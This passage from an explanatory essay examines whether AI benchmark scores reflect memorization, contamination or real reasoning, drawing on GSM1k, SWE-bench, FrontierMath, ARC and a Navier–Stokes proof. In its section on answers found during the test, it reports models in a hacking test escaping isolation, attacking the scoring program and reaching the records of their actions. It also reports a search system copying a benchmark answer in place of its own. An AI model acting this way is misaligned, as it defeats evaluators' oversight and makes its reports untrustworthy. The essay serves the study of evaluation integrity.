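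This is decent evidence that ambiguity caused a good part of the original drop, but the filter may have been too strict. One rejected clause says some of a player's three-point baskets turned out to be two-pointers, which does change the total. Another says an item had been on sale for €12 "last month", which most readers would ignore. The judge was also a language model, and if language models tend to be confused by the same clauses, a filter based on one model's judgment will remove the questions that others get wrong. A second model used as judge kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, and the drops remained close to zero. That reduces this concern, but people should judge the clauses.

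Ambiguity did not cause all of the original failures. One question asks what Liam should pay *now* for school supplies and mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took 10% off every price and answered $261.90, which no sensible reading of the question supports. The rerun suggests that newer models rarely make this kind of mistake, though 117 questions may be too few to detect a drop of a few points.

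### When the old method no longer works

Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the solution method unchanged, so a model that learned the method from a near-duplicate will pass. Huang and colleagues therefore made a second version of each of their 279 MATH problems, with an edit that looks small but makes the original method fail. Twelve doctoral students wrote the changes, and a second person checked every answer.

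In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbors, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered problem, the three present in a particular order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in half of 20 attempts. In about a third of its failures, it treated the new condition as requiring only three consecutive seats and gave the old answer.

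| Model | Original | Same method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

All 18 models did worse on problems altered so that the original method no longer worked. Misapplying that method can't explain the whole drop, because the altered problems are also harder. The students who altered them often raised the degree of a polynomial or made a number too large for trial and error, which makes a problem harder even for a model with no memory of the original.

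The kind of mistake a model makes can help separate the two causes. A model that fails because the problem is hard should make varied mistakes, while one that repeats the old solution should make the particular mistakes that solution leads to. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's failures on problems where it had solved an easier version, and attributed 40% to memorization, compared with 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Twenty cases is a very small sample, and deciding that a solution shows memorization takes some guesswork. But if the 40% is about right, memorization accounts for six or seven points of o1-mini's 16-point drop, and difficulty accounts for the rest.

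That weakness supports the same-method version of the objection for some of the questions, but it leaves most of o1-mini's score unexplained. The model solved 78.5% of the problems on which the remembered method was useless or misleading.

#### Familiar tasks, unfamiliar rules

Another approach is to keep the task but change its rules, so that the usual method gives the wrong answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models of the time to add in base 9 instead of base 10, for example, or to judge chess openings with the starting places of knights and bishops swapped. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 and 5 make one nine with three left over. A model that adds in base 10 will answer 62. The models managed some of the altered tasks, but they did consistently and substantially worse than under the normal rules.

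The models' partial success is evidence against pure recitation, while the drop in performance shows that their skill was partly tied to the usual rules, as most people's would be. Someone who adds quickly in base 10 has to slow down in base 9, although an adult who understands the idea should get the right answer given enough time.

Questions with altered rules are also hard to write. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions. The reviewers found that the official answers to 16 of them were wrong or unphysical. They also removed three questions about imaginary universes because the invented rules were too vague to settle the answer. If the standard version of a task has been corrected for years and the altered version is new, mistakes in the new answer key may explain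 part of the drop in a model's score.

### Right once and right every time

A model can also fail on a variant because it is unreliable, even if it never memorized the original. Google researchers built the benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) around this problem, using questions meant to be easy for people. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the color of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

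The 544 questions come in families of four, each with a newly written question and three close variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) says the variants change the wording, objects or layout. The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required the models to answer consistently correctly across repeated tries and variants, those five averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

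Small random errors are enough to produce a drop like the one from 97% to 86%, so the drop doesn't by itself show that the model learned one version of a question and can't handle the next. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97<sup>4</sup>, or 89%, of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The drop looks large because the stricter score counts a whole family of questions as failed after one mistake.

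Recall would produce a different pattern. In MetaMath's case, the model did well on the published wording and badly on close variants, and GPT-3 answered a changed sum with the answer to a famous one. Here, none of the four questions in a family is famous, and Kelly and colleagues wrote the first one themselves, so no stored copy should favor it over the others. Each of the top five models succeeded at least once in every family, so they could do the task but sometimes failed. Those failures matter a great deal to anyone who wants to rely on the models, but they are almost no evidence about what was in the training data.

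The way Kelly and colleagues chose the questions also lowers the scores. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. So the exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, which is reasonable for a test meant to find weak spots.

The source of the errors is more informative than the gap. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less on visual problems than on text. A model that misreads the color of a letter will give a wrong answer however well it reasons and however many similar questions it has practiced. Models failed far more often on other visual tests from the same year. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting tangled loops, GPT-5.5 solved 9 of 85 problems, while people averaged 96.1%. On the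 counting questions of *HumanSightBench* (2026), no model, including GPT-6 Astra, got more than 27.5% right. These failures are evidence of poor visual perception, so a critic who cites them to show that a model recites its mathematics needs a further argument.

#### People slip too

Comparing models with an ideal reasoner leaves out how people do on the same changed questions. *FlowBench* (2026), which asks about the positions of objects in a scene after an imagined movement, reports results for both models and people. People were right on 84% of the questions where the movement left the answer unchanged, but on only 68.5% of those where it changed the answer, mainly because they failed to update the scene. Their mistakes were much like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's about the round table, and nobody would conclude from them that the people had memorized the test.

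GPT-6 Astra did better than the people. It correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations, such as which of two objects is closer, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions that required judging a distance against a limit, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. Still, a drop on altered questions is a failing specific to models only if people with the same time and instructions don't show it, and most of the tests above didn't include that comparison.

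### Practicing on the generator

So far, only the tester has had the generator. But testers often publish their generators so that others can check the results, as Apple did with the GSM-Symbolic templates. A generator is also well suited to reinforcement learning, because it produces endless problems along with their answers. When a developer attaches it to a training run, it becomes part of a *reinforcement-learning environment*, a program that sets tasks and scores the model's attempts.

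Once a model has trained on problems from a generator, each new problem from it is a near-duplicate of thousands that the model has practiced. The counting argument still holds, because the model can't have stored 10<sup>40</sup> sums, but the objection that it has practiced the same task is now true. Developers don't need the original program to train a model this way, because anyone who has seen a few of the questions can write a similar generator or ask a model to write one.

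Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the effect of such training by fine-tuning Phi-3.5 on 10,000 generated problems with one extra condition, made from templates kept separate from the test. The model got slightly better at new problems with one extra condition and worse at problems with two. They concluded that more training data probably won't improve reasoning. One small model and one round of fine-tuning can't support such a broad claim, especially since fine-tuning alone sometimes lowers scores, as it did for Olmo 3. In the knights-and-knaves experiments, training on generated puzzles did improve performance on unseen ones. And o1-preview had already scored 94.0% on problems with two extra conditions, though nobody outside OpenAI knows what it was trained on.

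The design of the experiment is more useful than its result. A tester who suspects that a model has practiced on a generator's problems can push the generator past its usual settings, with more conditions, longer numbers or a changed rule. Accuracy should fall sharply just outside the usual range if the model learned only that range, but slowly if it learned the general method, roughly as fast as small errors at each step add up. A model that knows the method and gets each step right 99% of the time should still solve about 90% of ten-step problems and 82% of twenty-step ones.

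This works only until the developer also widens the range, which takes a few minutes. A tester can make the training less effective by withholding the generator, or at least most of the questions, from developers. Kelly and colleagues published only about a fifth of their questions.

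## Test questions kept private

A tester who keeps questions secret from developers still has to give them to the model. With an open model this is safe, because the tester can download its parameters and run the test on an offline computer. A closed model such as GPT-6 Astra runs only on its owner's machines, so the tester has to send the questions through the company's *API*, the interface that lets outside programs use the model. The tester then scores the replies against a private answer key. The company receives the questions but not the key.

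ARC Prize's contracts require the companies it tests not to retain any data from the test. It also turns off web search, because a search query could expose part of a question on the web. It still expects some leakage over time, so it calls the tasks it sends to companies *semi-private*. It reserves a separate *private* set for its competition, in which contestants submit programs that the organizers run on the hidden tasks.

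A drop in score from public to private questions suggests contamination only if the two sets are equally hard. On ARC-AGI-1 the public tasks are easier, and ARC Prize treats a gap of up to 10 percentage points as normal. On ARC-AGI-3 the public games are harder, and ARC Prize allows 15 points. ARC Prize matched the sets closely only for ARC-AGI-2, where it allows 3 points. A 9-point drop on the semi-private tasks is therefore normal on ARC-AGI-1 but suspicious on ARC-AGI-2.

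### A private twin for GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, the most careful attempt to build a matched set. The researchers, at the data-labeling company Scale AI, wanted a private counterpart to GSM8K, the public benchmark of school word problems. Paid writers looked at three GSM8K questions and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each question without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. They also discarded questions until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, which avoids GSM-Symbolic's problem of larger numbers. They kept 1,205 of the 2,108 questions.

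People shown four GSM8K questions and one from the new set picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K questions or 4.36 new ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets, though models that old solve few word problems of any kind.

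The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new questions. Both tests have more than 1,200 questions, so for a model that scores around 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3 points. Chance could easily produce a drop of 1 or 2 points, but not 8. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new questions at nearly every size. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of the time showed little or no drop.

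Either the leading developers had cleaned their data better, or their models could solve the questions even without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues prefer the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Even models with large drops could solve many of the new questions. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of them.

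To see whether memorization caused the drops, the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to drop more, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the models identically and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. A correlation of that size leaves most of the variation in the drops unexplained. (The paper's abstract gives 0.36 as the squared correlation, which would be a much stronger link, but the main text gives it as the correlation.)

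The Llemma models are one exception. Their published training data included a few GSM8K questions, and they assigned the test text a very high probability, yet their scores hardly dropped. Another is a version of Mistral trained on synthetic solutions, which had one of the largest drops but assigned the test text a fairly low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it learned the right chains of reasoning for GSM8K without training on the questions themselves. They also suggest that some developers may have collected data similar to the benchmark, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores. So exact copies of test questions in the training data explain part of the drop, and practice on similar questions probably explains more of it.

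### The software bugs that models remembered

SWE-bench Verified, the fixed benchmark of 500 software bugs, is the clearest recent case in which the objection was right. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI had built it from bugs in public code, and OpenAI's own models were among those that had memorized the answers.

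OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to get details of the real fix. GPT-5 could see the fix, so another model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID to reproduce the fix and its line numbers, in a task where the fix changed the end of a rule for valid usernames. GPT-5.2 was given part of a sentence from a task description and wrote the fix's new condition exactly.

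The third example shows that Claude Opus 4.5 had memorized part of Astropy, a code library for astronomers, but not that it had memorized the solution. Claude quoted several lines of code and the comment above them word for word, but the fix was to delete those lines. They were in the public code before the fix, and any model that takes the test receives that code.

Models memorize popular code in general, so it is important to compare benchmark code with code from outside the benchmark. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a comparison in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench fixes far more often than similar code from elsewhere.

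#### What the flawed tasks reveal

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. The engineers found serious flaws in about 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Often the hidden tests required something the task never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function. A model working from the description alone could pass such a test only by luck.

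The flawed tasks are useful for detecting contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the fact that Django, a toolkit for building websites, had introduced such a parameter around version 4.1.

The 31 tasks are 6.2% of the benchmark, so recall on them can't have added more than 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. Recall may also have helped on ordinary tasks, where nobody can tell it apart from skill. The objection was right about the benchmark, but GPT-5.2 also repaired most of the new bugs in SWE-rebench, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model couldn't repair software.

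#### A replacement that lasted months

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes three sets of tasks. One is public, and another is held out so that testers can compare the two later. Both come from projects under *copyleft* licenses, which require anyone who distributes modified code to share it on the same terms. The benchmark's creators hoped these licenses would keep the code out of training data. The third set comes from startups' private code. When OpenAI questioned models about the public set, it found fewer and milder signs of memorization, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

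Scores on Pro were much lower at first. Clauday's *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* reports 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on Verified and 45.9% on Pro, and concludes that "half the apparent skill was leakage." That doesn't follow, because the creators of Pro chose longer and harder tasks. Comparing scores on Pro's public and held-out sets would be a much better test of leakage, since the two sets come from similar projects.

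The best score on Pro's public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited the 731 public tasks, judged about 30% broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% must include at least 10 points from broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that incomplete fixes pass. By either of OpenAI's two counts, there are too few lenient tasks to account for all 10 points, so models must also have passed some tasks with hidden or misleading requirements. The audit doesn't establish whether they guessed well or remembered the fixes.

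Newer benchmarks avoid public code history altogether. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses 100 new tasks written by experts, keeps 76 of them private, and checks the tasks for close matches in 93 public datasets.

OpenAI made a similar change to its security tests because it worried that models had learned about old vulnerabilities in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public ExploitBench but 39.0% on an internal version built from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Nobody has shown that the two versions are equally hard, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about contamination. But during the newer test, Astra also found and used two vulnerabilities that nobody had known about, so it can't have remembered them from training.

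### FrontierMath and the sponsor with the answers

A private test protects against contamination only if the developers being tested don't hold the questions. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard original mathematics problems, didn't meet this condition for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI paid for 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the problems and solutions for all but a set of 50, for which it would get only the problems.

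Epoch AI, the research group that made the benchmark, announced it in November 2024 but couldn't name OpenAI as the sponsor without the company's permission. It got permission shortly before OpenAI announced a record score for o3 in December. It didn't explain who owned the problems and who could see them until after that announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems hadn't known that an AI company was paying for them.

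In a reply quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, who believed OpenAI's score but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the held-out problems. Even a developer that keeps such a promise can benefit from seeing the questions, for example by collecting training data on the same topics or releasing whichever version of the model scores best.

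The division is cleaner in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 problems, while Epoch AI withholds both the problems and the solutions for the other 20. In two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the withheld 20. It therefore solved 25% of the withheld problems and 11% of those OpenAI had. Contamination would produce the opposite pattern. With so few solved problems, however, a split at least this favorable to the withheld set would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

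Scores have since become too high for OpenAI's access to the problems to explain. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4. A model that knew the answers to the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and could solve nothing else would have scored at most 58% on the original 48. Unless the revision greatly changed the share of problems OpenAI had access to, Astra must have solved nearly all the withheld ones.

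Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on FrontierMath's revised Tier 4, although Anthropic had less access to the problems. Epoch AI can't share OpenAI's problems with other companies without written permission. In Epoch AI's own tests in June, Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Fable 5 also scored 87% on the first three tiers. These results don't rule out the same-method and same-task versions of the objection, since any developer can train its models on advanced mathematics.

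### Why practice leaves no gap on ARC

A model that has memorized the public questions does worse on a matched set of private ones, so comparing the two scores can detect memorization. It can't detect practice on thousands of similar questions, because that raises both scores and the gap stays small.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) describe sets of 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks for ARC-AGI-2, and worry that these hidden tasks resemble the public ones too closely. If developers trained on many ARC-like puzzles, as the ARC team suspects, this resemblance would explain a small gap between public and private scores on ARC's first two benchmarks. In one transcript, Gemini 3 used ARC's color code without being told it, but the code is public, so this doesn't suggest that any hidden task leaked. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much this familiarity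 with ARC helps.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize checks for overfitting by comparing public and semi-private scores, but scores this close to 100% leave little room for a gap. The fully private set can't be used to check these models because it is for programs that contestants submit. The best 2025 submission, built around a 4-billion-parameter model, scored 24%.

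*ARC-AGI-3* recommends that designers make private tasks unlike anything in the public examples. This makes practice on the public examples less useful, but it also removes the matched comparison between the two sets, because nobody can say how large a gap in scores to expect from difficulty alone.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games rose quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in the spring of 2026. By September, OpenAI listed Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, or 99.9% when its reasoning was preserved between moves.

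The difference between Astra's two scores is evidence against stored solutions, although a rise that fast could make a critic suspect that the games had leaked. The games and the model were the same in both set-ups, and a model with stored solutions shouldn't lose more than a third of its score because it can't look back at its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize also published Astra's notes, in which the model works out each game's rules in an improvised shorthand. Astra may still have practiced on similar games, and neither observation is evidence against that.

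### How a secret test wears out

Testing a closed model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. That company could have a strong model or a paid expert answer them, so withholding the answers is only partial protection. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept back a few finished GSM1k questions and never sent them to anyone. If a later model does better on the questions sent through APIs than on those kept back, the likely reason is a leak.

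A developer can also overfit a private test without seeing any of its questions, by submitting many versions of a model and reporting only the best score. Suppose 20 versions can each solve half of all tasks of some kind. On a private set of 120 such tasks, each version's score has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest score will typically be about 58%, which is 8 points above every version's true success rate.

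ARC Prize publishes a single run and tells companies not to use its tests as a development tool. Its 2025 competition drew 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, about ten per team. The interim rankings used the semi-private set and the final rankings used the private set, so any lucky gains a team made by tuning its program to the interim scores did not carry over to the final.

Contractors are harder to guard against, because contracts about data retention don't cover the reuse of ideas. Scale AI made GSM1k by showing paid writers three public questions and asking for more like them, and any developer can order training data in the same way. The same people may write for both, and a writer who has a good idea for a secret test question could easily use a variation of it in training data.

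### Answers found during the test

Many models now search the web while they work, so they can find an answer that was never in their training data. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, call this *search-time contamination*. They tested three search-based systems from Perplexity on public benchmarks and checked every page the systems retrieved for copies of the questions hosted on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets.

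On Humanity's Last Exam, the systems found copies of about 3.4% of the 2,500 questions, along with their answers. In one case, a system worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset and gave that instead. The share of questions found with answers was about 1% for SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

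The questions whose answers were easy to find might also have been easier to solve, so Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the same questions. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, copying from the site added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam. Search roughly tripled one system's score on that exam. Some of that gain may have come from copies on other sites, but much of it must have come from ordinary research.

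In 2025, the systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic almost never opened a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the datasets there. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports some contamination on every benchmark it examined, and recommends testing in isolated environments, publishing search records and keeping questions private.

A private test is safe from this as long as no copy is online and the model can't break into wherever the answers are kept. Such a break-in is now a real possibility. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, describe an incident in July 2026 in which models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into another organization's systems. OpenAI, which was running the test with some safeguards deliberately relaxed, first said that the models had reached an answer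 key, but an independent investigation concluded that they had been attacking the scoring program. Angulo et al. also warn that a break-in can extend to the records of what the model did, as it did here, so reading the transcript afterward may not reveal the break-in.

### What outsiders can't check

If a test's questions stayed secret, the objection that the model trained on exact copies of them is false. The objection that it trained on near-duplicates is also false, provided the writers didn't rework public questions. Angulo and colleagues argue that secrecy blocks only one of five routes by which answers reach a model. Another is the source material for the questions. In their example, experts write a secret genetics test from published case reports, and a model trained on the reports can recall the answers without having seen the test.

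Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding such problems. Spiesberger and colleagues could search Olmo 3's training data for duplicates because they had the benchmark questions. Only the holder of a private test can run that search, and the holder rarely has the training data. Mistakes in the test are also harder to find. SWE-bench Verified was public and engineers had screened every task, yet many serious flaws remained for a year and a half. A secret benchmark could have just as many, and a critic might mistake the resulting failures for limits of the model.

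Testers can reduce these drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues published 50 sample questions and promised to release the rest by June 2025. An outside panel that includes Melanie Mitchell reviews ARC Prize's methods, but not each result. First Proof, a set of research problems from mathematicians, published its questions and encrypted only the answers.

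## Problems that nobody had solved

A model can't recall the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Solving an open problem should therefore rule out the exact-copy version of the objection, but only if the problem really is open. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the solutions, and Weil deleted the announcement.

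The searches were useful, since a proof can go unnoticed for decades in a paper about something else. But finding a proof is a different ability from constructing one. GPT-5 also didn't need to have been trained on those papers, because it could look them up while it worked. After a model solves an open problem, someone has to search the literature for an earlier solution, preferably someone motivated to find one.

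Models have since solved Erdős problems that had no known solution, such as the unit distance problem in May 2026.

### First Proof

Mathematicians can reduce the risk of an overlooked solution by setting problems from their own current research. Eleven mathematicians did this in February 2026 in a test called First Proof. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, describes the ten problems as lemmas, small theorems proved on the way to a larger result. The organizers encrypted their own proofs and released them nine days after the questions. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University, one of the organizers, said they had looked for problems that needed some originality, not just a mix of standard techniques.

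In the organizers' own trials, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only the ninth and tenth were correct. A proof nearly identical to the ninth turned out to exist already. A sketch of the first proof had also leaked, through an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the Fields Medal winner who had set the problem, but the models still couldn't fill in the gaps. Without the first and ninth problems, their score was one out of eight.

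Hairer's problem shows how little the ingredients version of the objection explains. If the models had trained on the sketch, they had more than the ingredients, since they also had a plan for combining them, and they failed anyway. (Nobody has shown that they did train on it.)

OpenAI made its own attempt with its newest internal models, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought six of the ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. Mathematicians soon pointed to possible gaps in at least one of them. Human experts had also given the models feedback during the week, which the rules of First Proof did not allow. An expert who says "that approach won't work, try this one" may have supplied the idea the model was supposed to find, even if the solution was not in the training data.

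### Borrowed ideas

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra, a model it was still developing, had made ten advances in mathematics. The company put the cost of the computation at $2,000. This time the theorems were new, but mathematicians found that the proofs used some existing ideas.

One result improves the best known limit on how tightly balls can fill a space of 1,000 or more dimensions. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016. Astra's proof presented the argument as original, which Miller calls plagiarism.

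Another result concerns *groups*, collections of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that can be carried out one after another and undone. A group is *sofic* if shuffles of a finite set of objects can imitate it with as few errors as anyone likes. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic, and Astra's proof gives one that isn't. The key step combines ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology, who co-wrote both, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary."

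Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, was stunned by the proof until he read it as he would a colleague's. He and others found it less novel than it had looked. Howlett concludes that the model has superhuman patience for assembling puzzle pieces but lacks the ability to make a profound intellectual leap.

Critics had moved from claiming that answers were copied to claiming that ideas were borrowed, and the evidence for borrowing is good. But the same-method version of the objection requires an older problem whose solution is enough to solve the new one, and the evidence does not show that. If the 2016 argument had been enough for the better packing limit, Miller and his collaborator could have obtained that limit in 2016. Thom knew both papers on groups better than anyone, yet seven years passed without a published proof that combined them. In both cases the training data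 probably contained important parts of the solution, but solving the problem still required finding the right parts and fitting them together.

The remaining version of the objection is that the proof's ingredients were in the training data, and that assembling parts is a lesser achievement than inventing them. That may be a fair judgment of the proof, but it is not a reason to doubt that Astra can prove new theorems. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had said about First Proof that "nothing in math is totally without precedent."

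The search for precedents was also biased, because mathematicians looked for earlier ideas in proofs that had succeeded, and many problems that models fail to solve also have promising recent papers about them. A critic could correct for this by asking experts to rate how close published work had come to solving each problem, without telling them which ones the model solved. If the model succeeded mainly on problems that people had nearly solved, that would be evidence about what it can't do.

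### The Navier–Stokes proof

The most serious dispute about borrowed ideas concerns work that nobody had published. It began with a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they state that

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u* · ∇)*u* = −∇*p* + *ν*∇<sup>2</sup>*u* + *f*

where *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure, *ν* its viscosity and *f* an outside force, all for a fluid of density 1. With *ν* set to zero, they become the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether a smooth flow can *blow up*, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

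OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8 that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. In the proof, a smooth force sets up a vortex in a fluid at rest. The vortex spirals inward, stretches and speeds up until the equations break down, while the fluid's energy stays finite. OpenAI published the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

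Making a fluid blow up is easy if the force may be infinite. You can choose any velocity that goes to infinity and use the equation to calculate the force it requires, but that force will normally go to infinity too. The prize requires the force to remain smooth, so the large terms in the equation must cancel. The simpler equation d*u*/d*t* = *u*<sup>2</sup> + *f* shows how this can happen. If *u* = 1/(1 − *t*), then d*u*/d*t* and *u*<sup>2</sup> both equal 1/(1 − *t*)<sup>2</sup>. Both go to infinity as *t* approaches 1, but the force *f* stays zero. OpenAI's proof achieves a similar cancellation in three dimensions, where viscosity makes this harder.

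#### Who had proved what

Two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had introduced this approach years earlier. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains their method. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution with a smooth force, and combined the layers into a solution that blows up. But the combined force was no longer smooth.

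Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, spent about a year trying to fix this with the help of several models. They worked in their own time and put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. They succeeded for the Euler equations in August.

| Equations | Outside force | Who proved a blowup | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | Not smooth | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | By 2023 |
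| Euler | Smooth | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with several models | August 2026 |
| Euler | None | OpenAI's agents | September 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes | Smooth | OpenAI's agents | September 2026 |

OpenAI heard a rumor on September 1 that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's prize problems. It set a new internal model to work on all the open prize problems, using large groups of *agents*, which are copies of the model that can run code, message each other and read a stored copy of the internet. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle the Euler equations without an outside force. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other problems and gave them the Euler proof to build on. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working in it when it finished, 88 hours after the start, and had used roughly 130 billion tokens.

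OpenAI says it traced the rumor to Alpöge and Buckmaster only afterwards, and it recognizes that they were the first to prove the Euler result with a smooth force.

#### Could the drafts have helped?

Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. By his account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), the company told him that the model did not look up user data, but it did not answer the question about training. OpenAI states in its announcement that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, and that "no specific user data was accessed". The company also says it can't rule out, though it thinks it unlikely, that "de-identified" data (data stripped of names and other personal details) from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

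Even if the model had trained on every draft, the exact-copy version of the objection would be false. Alpöge and Buckmaster had no proof for Navier–Stokes, only an unverified one for an easier version, and they hadn't solved Euler without a force. A proof for Euler also can't simply be reworded into one for Navier–Stokes, because even a tiny amount of friction profoundly changes how a fluid behaves.

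But the drafts contained a way past the obstacle that had stopped Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, at least for a fluid without friction. If the model learned it there, the same-method version of the objection would apply to the most important step in the proof. The dates don't rule this out, since OpenAI began training the new model on August 28, almost two weeks after the pair's breakthrough, and switched to a further trained version while the agents were working.

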